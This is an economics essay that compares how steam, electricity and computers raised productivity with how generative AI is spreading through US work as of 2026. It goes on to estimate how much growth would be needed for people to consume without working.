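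In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Many said that output had risen 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Manufacturers with good results were probably more eager to report them, so the average gain may have been smaller. But even a 5% gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

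Individual motors for each machine became the most common system only in the 1920s, and productivity rose sharply at about the same time. Output per hour in US manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year in the three decades before 1919 and by 3.1% a year between 1919 and 1953. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after three decades below 1%. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause.

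Electricity probably wasn't the only cause of the surge in manufacturing productivity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages had risen 50% to 70% relative to prices. David and Wright argue that expensive labour led employers to hire more carefully and keep workers longer, which also made the new factories more productive. The surge was much weaker outside manufacturing. TFP in the whole private economy grew by 22% over the decade, or about 2% a year.

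Old factories were only part of the reason electricity spread slowly. David and Wright attribute the delay largely to them, because a steam-powered plant in good condition was usually not worth replacing. But manufacturers also chose steam for much of their new capacity. By Devine's figures, factories added about 4.0 million horsepower of steam engines and 4.1 million of electric motors between 1899 and 1909. In the next decade they added 11 million horsepower of electric motors, while steam capacity fell slightly.

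The supply of electricity changed between those decades. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919 power companies, using large steam turbines, supplied the power for 57% of it, and their inflation-adjusted prices had fallen substantially. Toolmakers also had to redesign their products. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. Much of the delay therefore came from missing complements, the other products and services that made motors worth buying.

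### Computers and Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David answered that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. His *Computer and Dynamo* explicitly compares the computer to the dynamo, an electric generator. According to a summary of his argument on History News Network, an observer in 1900, two decades after the first light bulbs, would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

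David's comparison held up well, as US productivity growth picked up five years after he first presented it in 1990. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve estimated how much of the growth came from information technology (computers, software and telecommunications equipment). The table uses their figures as Crafts reports them, in percentage points a year.

| Source of labour productivity growth | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
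|---|---|---|---|
| More information technology per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Higher productivity in making it | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Total | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Information technology accounts for all of the acceleration in productivity growth after 1995, and it was already contributing half of the growth when Solow made his remark. Growth looked poor in those years because its other sources were weak. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, therefore suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers, and sooner.

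The yearly contributions add up to about 27% for information technology in the 28 years to 2001, compared with 21% for steam over 150 years. US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality more fully than was done in the steam estimates, which Crafts thinks adds a little under 0.2 points a year to the figures for computers. Without this difference, computers contributed about as much in 28 years as steam did in 150.

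The boom lasted about ten years, and in the 2010s productivity grew about half as fast. One likely reason is that computing's share of business income fell after 2000, so later improvements in computers added less to productivity growth.

The next table compares the three histories. For computers it starts in 1971, which *General purpose technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) gives as the start of the information technology era.

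| | Steam in Britain | Electric motors in US factories | Computers in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1769 | 1873 | 1971 |
| First productive use | Earlier engines already in mines | 1883 | Larger computers already in offices |
| Half of possible use | 1830 (level with water) | About 1918 | No single measure like horsepower |
| Intensive use | From about 1850 | 1920s | 1990s |
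| Largest productivity gains | 1850–1870 | 1919–1929 | 1995–2004 |

The delay between the starting date and the largest productivity gains was 81 years for steam, 46 for electricity and 24 for computers. If it halved again, AI's largest gains would come within about 12 years of its starting date, but three cases are too few to establish a trend when one of them depends so heavily on the date chosen. Engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, and counting from then gives a delay of about 50 years, no shorter than for electricity.

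### Adoption lags in 139 countries

Three studies that compare many technologies across countries found that adoption came more than 40 years after invention on average. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 47 years. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the work to 25 technologies and estimated an average lag of 42 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) added mobile networks and renewable energy and estimated 41 years.

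These lags measure the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. Records of first use are incomplete, so the researchers infer the arrival date from how use grew. Use usually grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so if growth is still slowing sharply, the technology probably arrived recently.

| Technology | Invention date | Average lag, Comin and Mestieri | Average lag, Fink and colleagues |
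|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised cotton spinning | 1779 | 130 years | 117 years |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 39 |
| Solar cells | 1954 | – | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | – | 2 |

Comin and Mestieri found that the lag is about 1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, or 0.8% shorter in Western countries. Extending the two studies' trends for rich countries to a technology invented in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives a lag of eight to ten years. Chatbots reached most rich countries far sooner because people could use them through equipment they already had.

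Part of the decline in lags is an artefact of the newer study's data ending in 2023. A technology invented in 2009 can't have a measured lag of more than 14 years, and countries that haven't yet adopted it are left out of the average. But this doesn't explain the short lag for personal computers, which within 17 years had reached 90% of the countries with usable estimates, long before the data ended.

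Some individual estimates are unreliable. Tractors, invented in 1892, have an average lag of 65 years in the newer study, and in at least half of the countries the estimated lag is 69 years, which puts adoption in 1961. The estimates for fertiliser also cluster in 1961, the first year of the main international series of farm statistics from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. These lags therefore probably reflect when the data began rather than when farmers bought tractors.

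Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries were adopting new technologies sooner and sooner after rich ones, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. They estimated intensity separately from the adoption lag, based on how high use eventually rises relative to the size of the economy. Outside the West, intensity averaged only 47% of the Western level, and the gap was wider for newer technologies.

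Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how technologies spread account for about three quarters of that widening, and in the twentieth century the gap widened because countries differed in how intensively they used technologies. The model takes these differences as given, so poor schooling or bad roads may have caused many of them. It is still good evidence that early access to a technology brings limited gains by itself.

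Fink and colleagues found that the gap in intensity has closed for mobile networks, and that developing countries are ahead on 4G. But they measured intensity by the number of people who live within reach of a network. That number includes a farmer who lives near a mast but owns no phone, so it is another measure of arrival rather than use.

### Which causes of delay apply to AI

Old equipment should delay AI less than it delayed electricity. Factory owners had to scrap working steam plants to switch to electricity, whereas most office workers can use AI on the computers they have. Falling prices can also give firms a reason to delay buying equipment. If a machine saves £10 a year and costs £100 now but £80 next year, a firm that waits a year loses £10 in savings but pays £20 less for the machine. A firm that pays for software by the month has no such reason to wait. This reasoning doesn't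 apply to robots, which firms have to buy and fit into existing buildings.

The need to reorganise is harder to avoid. A firm may have good reason to wait, because a process designed around this year's AI could soon be out of date. The history of electricity suggests that most of the benefit comes from reorganising, and that firms learn how to do it by trial and error. In 1926 engineers were still debating whether to drive machines individually or in groups, and a shoe factory in Maine ran its machines from a long shaft until 1962.

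Electricity may be a poor guide on this point. Powering machinery accounted for less than a tenth of manufacturers' costs, and probably nearer a twentieth, so replacing the steam engine without changing anything else could never save much. Labour earns about two thirds of national income, so an AI agent that took over an employee's work could save a great deal even if the firm did not reorganise. This applies only to AI that can do most of a job. Electricity is a better guide to AI that speeds up a few tasks.

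A lack of skills and complementary products also slowed the spread of electricity, and suppliers found ways to provide both. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free. AI could give its users similar help much more cheaply. But even with offers like Detroit Edison's, electric motors didn't supply half of factory power until nearly 1920.

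The histories are also a small and selective sample. Economists study steam, electricity and computers because these technologies turned out to matter, and economists disagree about which others were general-purpose technologies. David and Wright note that some lists range from the waterwheel to lasers, and worry that the concept is "getting out of hand". A different selection of technologies might give a different typical delay.

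The evidence is therefore a much better guide to which interval will be slow than to how long it will last. New technologies now arrive quickly, at least when they run on existing networks, but there is no comparable evidence that organisations learn to use them intensively any faster than before. For AI that works as a tool, a delay of 10 to 25 years between wide adoption and the largest gains would fit the historical record. The longer delays, 40 years for electricity and 80 for steam, arose partly because engineers still had to improve power stations and boilers.

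### Raising growth or sustaining it

As Jones suggested, great inventions may have kept US growth at about 2% a year rather than raised it. Consistent with this, Jovanovic and Rousseau found that productivity growth tended to be lower during the eras of electrification and information technology than in other periods.

Oliner and Sichel estimate that everything except information technology contributed a steady 0.64 to 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1974 and 2001. That is about a third of the long-run growth rate. Growth might have fallen that low without computers, though firms would probably have spent some of the money that went to computers on other equipment, and inventors would have worked on other things. Crafts warns that growth accounting can't show how fast productivity would have grown without the technology.

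Whether AI raises growth therefore depends partly on how much the other sources of growth contribute. If they add 0.7 percentage points a year and AI adds 1.3, AI will account for almost two thirds of productivity growth, but the total will still be 2%.

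## How fast AI is spreading, and what productivity figures show

By mid-2026 about three in five working-age Americans used generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. It helped with only about 6% of working hours. The share of hours is the better guide to productivity, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a month may still count as a user.

### Users, hours and firms

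Both figures come from a quarterly survey of American adults. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives the share who use AI for any purpose. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, gives the share of workers who use it in their job. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports the survey's figures for weekly use and hours.

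| Measure, United States | Late 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 46% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 31% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28% | 39% |
| Working hours in which it helps | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours that workers think it saves | 1.6% | 2.2% |

AI-assisted work hours rose by about half in under two years, and roughly three quarters of the increase came from new users. If weekly users work average hours, AI helped them for about 15% of their working time in late 2024 and 16% in mid-2026. The latter is about six and a half hours of a 40-hour week. Daily use is much rarer than weekly use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, puts it at 12% of workers in November 2025.

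Surveys disagree about whether use at work is still growing. Gallup also finds growth, but a survey by Jon Hartley and colleagues found a recent fall, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

The US Census Bureau surveys firms rather than people. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% did by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. It had reached 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied that tracks the survey. For firms with at least 250 employees, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) puts the average over the latest six surveys at 40.7%.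 Because of a presidential order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since 19 October, so later answers may not be comparable.

Other surveys give much higher figures for the same months. In late 2025 the Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI, while a survey of executives by the Atlanta Fed implied that 78% of the workforce had an employer that did. Firm size explains some of the gap, though less than Allen, who attributes most of it to size, suggests. Large firms use AI more, and the roughly 95% of American firms with fewer than 50 employees employ only 27% of workers. But when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weighted the Census answers by employment, the figure rose only to 32%. Much of the rest probably reflects what people count as using AI. The Atlanta Fed's list included robots and older kinds of machine learning,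 and only 54% of the workforce had an employer that used language models.

### Work reorganised around AI

Bonney and colleagues found that, among firms that use AI, 57% did so in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds of AI-using firms used it only to help workers with their tasks, not to take over any of those tasks. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* reports from the same survey that 16% of AI-using firms had replaced existing software or equipment with systems that include AI.

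AI use within jobs is common but varies by task. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which they did with AI. In two fifths of the tasks, more than 20% of workers used AI, but in no task did the share exceed 70%. Clerical workers used AI less than ratings of its abilities would predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. These ratings explain 7% to 44% of the differences in use between tasks. Estimates like Acemoglu's, which start from such ratings, may therefore be wrong about where the savings will occur as well as how large they will be.

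In the same survey, people with more experience of AI use it for more of their tasks. This suggests that they learn on one task and then try others, which is some reason to expect deeper use.

The closest measure of reorganised work is the use of AI agents, which carry out several steps of a job without instructions for each one. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey report (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion said their company was expanding its use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. A company can expand its use of agents without redesigning much work, so the 40% figure probably overstates how many large companies have reorganised.

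### Computers and the internet at the same age

AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, about 20% of people aged 18 to 64 used personal computers three years after they went on sale to the mass market, and about the same share used the internet after two years. For generative AI, the share was 46% two years after the release of ChatGPT and 56% after three.

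A change of method may explain a small part of this lead. The St. Louis Fed first reported 39.4% for August 2024, but the current series shows 44.6% for that quarter.

AI's lead over personal computers is smaller at work. The NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* puts workplace use at 28% for AI after two years and 25% for personal computers after three. In the current series, 41% of workers used AI in their job three years after ChatGPT's release, which would put AI well ahead of personal computers.

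The comparison of adoption rates favours AI because it runs on computers that people already have. Early adoption is also a poor guide to when productivity gains will come. The productivity boom that began in 1995 came 14 years after IBM launched its personal computer.

### From a faster task to a more productive firm

Experiments show that AI can make people much faster at particular tasks. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) describes the study behind the 14% gain in customer service that Acemoglu used. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a large software company and measured how many customer problems they resolved per hour. With an AI assistant, new and less skilled agents resolved 35% more, while the most experienced gained little or nothing. The assistant seems to have passed on the best agents' methods to the others.

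In another experiment, 758 management consultants worked on realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who had it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better results. On a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19% less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. A firm that uses AI for everything could therefore lose some of its productivity gains.

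A simple calculation connects these results to the whole economy:

gain in productivity ≈ share of hours in which AI helps × improvement in those hours

The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* used this approach in February 2026. The share of hours had risen from 4.1% to 5.7%, and studies of real workplaces find average productivity gains of 15% to 30%. Multiplying that 1.6-point rise by those gains gives 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth over a year. The share then rose by only 0.6 points, to 6.3%, by mid-2026. By the same method, AI contributed 0.1 to 0.2 points over that period.

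Both results assume that people put all the time they save into equally useful work. Hazan cites a study by the software company Workday that found workers spend 37% to 40% of the time AI saves on checking and correcting its output. But the calculation also leaves out work that agents do while nobody is using them. That probably matters little outside software so far, but will matter more as agents take on longer jobs.

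Executives report much smaller effects than the experiments suggest. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They reported that 69% of their firms used AI, but they themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Most (89%) said that AI had not changed sales per employee over the past three years, and the average reported gain was 0.29%.

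That average is approximate. Executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted a "small" gain, meaning anything under 5%, as 2.5%. An executive whose firm had gained 0.5% might well have chosen "no impact", so the true average could be several times higher.

The next table compares these estimates with the total rise in US productivity above its trend in the 2010s.

| Evidence | Gain so far | Average per year |
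|---|---|---|
| Executives' reports, three years to the end of 2025 | 0.3% | 0.1 points |
| Hours in mid-2026 × improvement of 15% to 30% | 0.9% to 1.9% | 0.3 to 0.5 points |
| Workers' own estimates of time saved, to mid-2026 | 2.2% | 0.6 points |
| Total rise above the 2010s trend since mid-2022 | About 3% | 0.7 points |

The workers' figure is best treated as an upper limit, because it measures time saved rather than extra output. Someone who finishes a report an hour early may spend that hour writing another, improving the first, or not working.

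Employment and pay have barely changed either. Tabarrok reports that in the latest Census round, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment over six months and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Yotzov and colleagues report that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment in Denmark up to 2024, for individual workers or whole workplaces. These findings are only indirect evidence about productivity, because workers can produce more without earning more or losing their jobs. The Danish data also end before AI agents were widely available.

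Some studies do find that firms or industries with more AI are more productive. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, finds a positive link, strongest for image recognition and process automation. The method controls for permanent differences between the groups it compares, but not for other changes that happened at the same time. Higher productivity could also lead firms to adopt AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI, and such firms may have more money and better managers.

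Executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% in that time, and American executives predict 2.25%, or about 0.75 percentage points a year. Their forecasts of their own firms' sales and employment have been accurate, but those forecasts were for only one year ahead and didn't involve a new technology.

### What the national figures show

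US labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, according to Syverson's paper for the Economic Innovation Group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Productivity growth has returned to its average since 1947, after an unusually slow decade. If the faster growth lasts, income per person after ten years will be about 7% higher than at the old rate.

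The timing makes it unlikely that AI started this acceleration. Growth picked up several months before the release of ChatGPT, when investment in AI was still very small compared with the economy. More than a year later, fewer than 4% of firms used AI to produce goods or services. Another possible cause, according to Syverson, is that Americans changed jobs and started businesses at a much higher rate during the pandemic, which may have moved workers into more productive firms.

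AI could still have contributed later, but so could other changes. The Economist notes that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. This raises the national average even if nobody becomes more productive.

Investment in AI also affects the figures before anyone uses the technology. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs put AI investment's contribution over the whole year at "basically zero". Imports probably explain much of the difference, since a chip from Taiwan adds to American investment but not to American output. Both estimates measure the effect of building data centres, not of using them to produce more. The San Francisco Fed found that underlying productivity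 growth was close to zero once it removed the effect of the investment surge.

Hazan reports a more optimistic estimate from Filippo Bontadini and his co-authors, who attribute half of the 2% average growth in US labour productivity between 2017 and 2024 to software and AI. This is an upper limit on what AI itself added, because the estimate includes ordinary software and most of the period came before generative AI.

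Comparing industries could separate AI's effect from causes that affect the whole economy. Syverson calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's own productivity growth by its share of working hours. He then compared how much this contribution changed between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025 with the sector's use of AI in 2025.

Sectors that used more AI had larger increases, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. Retail was the main exception, because it used little AI but had a large acceleration. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson warns that leaving retail out puts the result on "thin statistical ice".

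Retail belongs in the comparison because it is a large sector and its acceleration shows that something other than AI can produce gains of this size. The later period also begins three years before ChatGPT's release, so it includes the pandemic. Information, finance and professional services use the most AI, but they also moved to remote work more easily, which could have affected their productivity. The comparison would be more convincing if the high-AI sectors had pulled ahead only after 2022.

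### The productivity J-curve

Official figures could also understate AI's effect. When firms adopt a new technology, they spend time training staff and reorganising work. Statisticians count those hours, but not the resulting improvements in how the firm is organised. Measured productivity therefore falls or grows slowly at first and rises quickly later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

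Suppose that 100 workers each produce one unit of goods a year. For three years, five of them stop producing goods and redesign the firm's work around AI. Their redesign is worth as much as the goods they would have made, and from the following year it adds 20% of that value to output every year.

| Year | Workers redesigning | Goods, which statisticians count | Goods plus redesign | Measured growth | True growth |
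|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 100 | −5.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | 96 | 101 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 97 | 102 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 103 | 103 | 6.2% | 1.0% |

Measured productivity falls by 5% in the first year, although the workers produce as much value as before. It jumps by 6.2% in year 4, when the five workers go back to making goods. Measured TFP is too high from then on, because the extra three units are a return on unrecorded investment.

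In years 2 and 3, measured and true growth are almost the same even though five workers are still redesigning. The error in growth depends on the change in unmeasured investment, not on its size:

true growth ≈ measured growth + yearly rise in unmeasured investment, as a share of output

This limits how much the J-curve can explain. For official figures to understate US growth by half a percentage point a year for four years, unmeasured investment would have to rise by 2% of GDP, to about $600 billion a year. That is twice the roughly $300 billion that the largest AI companies invested in chips, power and other capital in 2025, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed, 2026). Unmeasured investment that large seems unlikely when most firms that use AI use it in only a few functions. The J-curve might be hiding a few tenths of a percentage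 point of annual growth, but it probably isn't hiding a boom.

The measurement error could become much larger as firms reorganise. Syverson reports that for some earlier technologies, measured productivity may have been too low for well over a decade, with a total error of more than 10%.

A theory that predicts slow growth now and fast growth later is hard to disprove with national figures, especially if "later" could mean 15 years. It would count against the theory if firms that finished reorganising around AI several years ago were no more productive than similar firms that never did, or if spending on reorganisation levelled off across the economy and productivity growth still didn't rise. In the second case, by the formula above, unmeasured investment could no longer be holding measured growth down.

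### Looking for signs of a take-off

National productivity figures reveal a large acceleration much sooner than a small one. If annual productivity growth typically differs from its trend by one percentage point, and each year's difference is independent of the last, it would take about eight years of data to distinguish a trend of 2.2% from one of 1.5% with reasonable confidence. A jump to 5% would be clear within a year or two. The present figures are therefore strong evidence that no take-off has begun, but they don't show whether AI is adding half a percentage point to growth or nothing.

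Even a clear acceleration in productivity wouldn't show whether the faster growth will last. Liberty Street Economics distinguishes a one-time rise in the level of output from a permanent increase in its growth rate. If AI raises productivity by a total of 7% spread over ten years, growth during that decade will look the same as the start of a lasting acceleration.

Growth of about 2% is also compatible with a take-off decades from now, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulation of past patterns. The key variable in that model is how quickly machines take over tasks from people, which no official statistic measures.

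Workers' estimates suggest that AI saves 2.2% of working hours. If AI has taken over that share of work, a rough guess is that it has reduced human work by about 0.6% a year since ChatGPT's release. Jones and Tonetti's figure for all past automation is 1.7% a year, and a take-off might require 5%. AI's contribution would have to grow several times over to reach that rate. This is possible if agents learn to do whole jobs, but it isn't yet visible in these data.

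Surveys of AI use could miss a shift from AI helping people with tasks to AI doing them alone. Bick and colleagues measure how many of the people who do a task use AI to help with it. Once AI does the task alone, nobody is left to report using AI for it, so the task drops out of the survey.

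## How much productivity consumption without work would need

If productivity took off, people could consume more, work less or do some of both. "Consumption without work" could mean three things. Most people might keep their jobs but work a much shorter week. A small minority might do all the work and support everyone else. Or work might become optional because machines could supply everything people need.

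### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that living standards in rich countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, leaving people little economic reason to work long hours. He expected them to want some work anyway, and suggested sharing the remaining work through three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

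Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, finds that American output per person is on course to reach about eight times its 1929 level by 2029, the top of the range Keynes predicted. But hours fell much less than Keynes expected. The average working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, and was still 38.5 in 2012.

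Those figures give a rough idea of how much growth Americans took as leisure. If output per person followed its long-run trend of 1.95% a year, it rose about 2.2-fold between 1930 and 1970. Because hours also fell by 17%, output per hour rose about 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, shorter hours account for about a fifth of that rise, but less than 2% of the rise between 1970 and 2012. The calculation ignores longer schooling and retirement, and changes in the share of people who work.

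Americans could have chosen a fifteen-hour week, which at today's output per hour would produce about three times as much per person as in 1929. Consumption would rise a little less than output because, according to Friedman, replacing worn-out equipment and paying for defence now take a larger share of output.

Friedman's main explanation for why hours stopped falling is inequality. The median family's income grew by 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973 but by only 0.3% a year from then until 2012, so most families had little new income to exchange for leisure. This fits the timing, since hours levelled off at about when income growth slowed. But inequality can't be the whole explanation, because a large minority did become much richer, and average hours would have fallen if they had worked substantially less. Friedman also mentions habit and the influence of other people's spending.

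### Ten times the output per hour

Suppose people want to keep today's consumption but work a tenth of today's hours. Output per hour must then rise tenfold. More generally,

required rise in output per hour = desired consumption / fraction of today's hours

where desired consumption is a multiple of today's. The table shows how many years that would take at different rates of productivity growth, starting from a week of 38.5 hours.

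| Goal | Required rise | At 2% a year | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-hour week, today's consumption | 2.6-fold | 48 years | 19 years | 10 years |
| A tenth of today's hours, today's consumption | 10-fold | 116 | 47 | 24 |
| A tenth of today's hours, twice today's consumption | 20-fold | 151 | 61 | 31 |
| A hundredth of today's hours, today's consumption | 100-fold | 233 | 94 | 48 |

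The table assumes that people take all further growth as leisure once they reach the desired level of consumption, which they have never done. If they took only a fifth of growth as leisure, as Americans did between 1930 and 1970, output per hour would have to rise 100,000-fold before hours fell by 90%. That would take about 580 years at 2% growth and 120 years at 10%, so how people divide growth between leisure and consumption matters at least as much as how fast productivity grows.

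A tenth of today's hours could mean that everyone works just under four hours a week, or that one worker in ten works full time. If surgeons worked four hours a week, a country would have to train about ten times as many of them. Having one worker in ten work full time would avoid the extra training, but those workers would have to support everyone else. If wages were the only income and everyone consumed the same amount, workers would have to give up 90% of what they earned.

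Farming shows that a small minority can supply an essential good for everyone. Nearly half of American workers farmed in 1870, and about 1% do now. But the people who left farming took other jobs because they wanted more than food.

### How much of the work AI would have to take over

According to the weak-link formulas with σ at 0.3, infinitely productive AI would need to take over tasks that make up 99.5% of today's costs to raise output tenfold if the output of all other tasks stayed fixed. The required share would fall to 80% if the freed workers and equipment moved to those other tasks. These are simplified calculations, not published estimates.

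For the question of working less, 80% is the relevant figure. In the 99.5% case, the people whose tasks AI takes over are already idle. If labour is spread across tasks in proportion to costs, output is ten times as high while people work only 0.5% of today's hours. To keep output at today's level, the fraction of hours they need to work is

(1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of costs in the tasks that AI takes over. The next table gives the value of s for each goal.

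| Hours needed for today's consumption | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 a week | 48% | 38% | 25% |
| A tenth of today's | 80% | 68% | 50% |
| A hundredth of today's | 96% | 90% | 75% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If AI did all cognitive work infinitely well, people could produce today's output in about 22 hours a week. This assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 and Jones and Tonetti's cost share of one third. To cut work to a tenth of today's hours, AI and robots would also have to do most physical work.

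As before, these figures are optimistic because they assume infinitely productive AI and workers who can move to any remaining task. If most of the remaining work were nursing and electrical repairs, many people would need years of retraining before they could share it.

### When nobody needs to work

Work can become optional only if machines can do every essential task, because higher productivity can reduce the hours people must spend on such a task but not to zero. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5, output falls to zero if people stop doing task B and no machine replaces them, even with unlimited A. Society could leave nonessential tasks to volunteers or do without them.

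Machines would also have to produce enough to replace themselves as well as support everyone. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study a related financial condition. In their model, workers' savings initially help pay for automation. If automation reduces wages too quickly, it can cut off some of its own funding. The economy reaches "breakaway" when

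savings from capital income + savings from AI income ≥ investment needed to maintain and extend automation

Suppose output is 100 and the required investment is 24. If owners of machines and AI save 40% of their income, their savings can cover that investment once they earn 60. This can happen while people still do many tasks. Machines might also do nearly everything while automation still depends on workers' savings. Breakaway only means that automation can continue without those savings, so it doesn't make work optional by itself.

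The model also describes how a working minority might emerge. A job needs a person as long as machines can't do at least one of its core tasks. If each job has ten core tasks and automation reaches tasks at random, 65% of jobs still need a person when machines can do 90% of tasks. When machines can do 99% of tasks, about 10% of jobs still need a person. Total labour income can then shrink towards zero because so few jobs are left, while average pay in those jobs stays the same or rises.

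These percentages are probably too high, because firms could combine the leftover tasks from several jobs into one job. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution above 1 between the two. It therefore shows how automation might finance itself if human work were not a weak link, but it does not estimate when that might happen.

### Who receives the income

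An economy could produce enough for everyone without giving everyone the means to buy it. In Restrepo's model, wages stay positive after machines can do all essential work, because employing a worker frees computing power for other uses. But no firm would pay a worker more than the cost of the computing power that could do the same job, so wages stop growing while output continues to rise.

If computers can do nine times as much work as all people together, labour can earn at most 10% of output. If computing power then doubles every year and the number of workers stays the same, that limit falls to about 0.01% after ten years. Anyone who wanted to stop working would need to own capital or receive transfers.

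Restrepo also proves that total wages would be higher than in an economy without AI. Otherwise, workers could produce more by setting up their own economy with only the old methods. The proof compares full automation with an economy that has no computing power, so it doesn't show that workers would earn more than they do today. Thompson and colleagues make this objection and add that wages have tended to fall when automation takes over workers' most expert tasks. They also warn that owners of AI might gain enough political power to change how income is divided.

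Labour's share of income in United States businesses outside farming was already down to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that, by a broader measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income.

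AI can explain only a small part of the decline in US workers' share of national income, because most of it came before generative AI. The share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). But the latest figures show how productivity can rise without much benefit to workers. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by only 0.7%.

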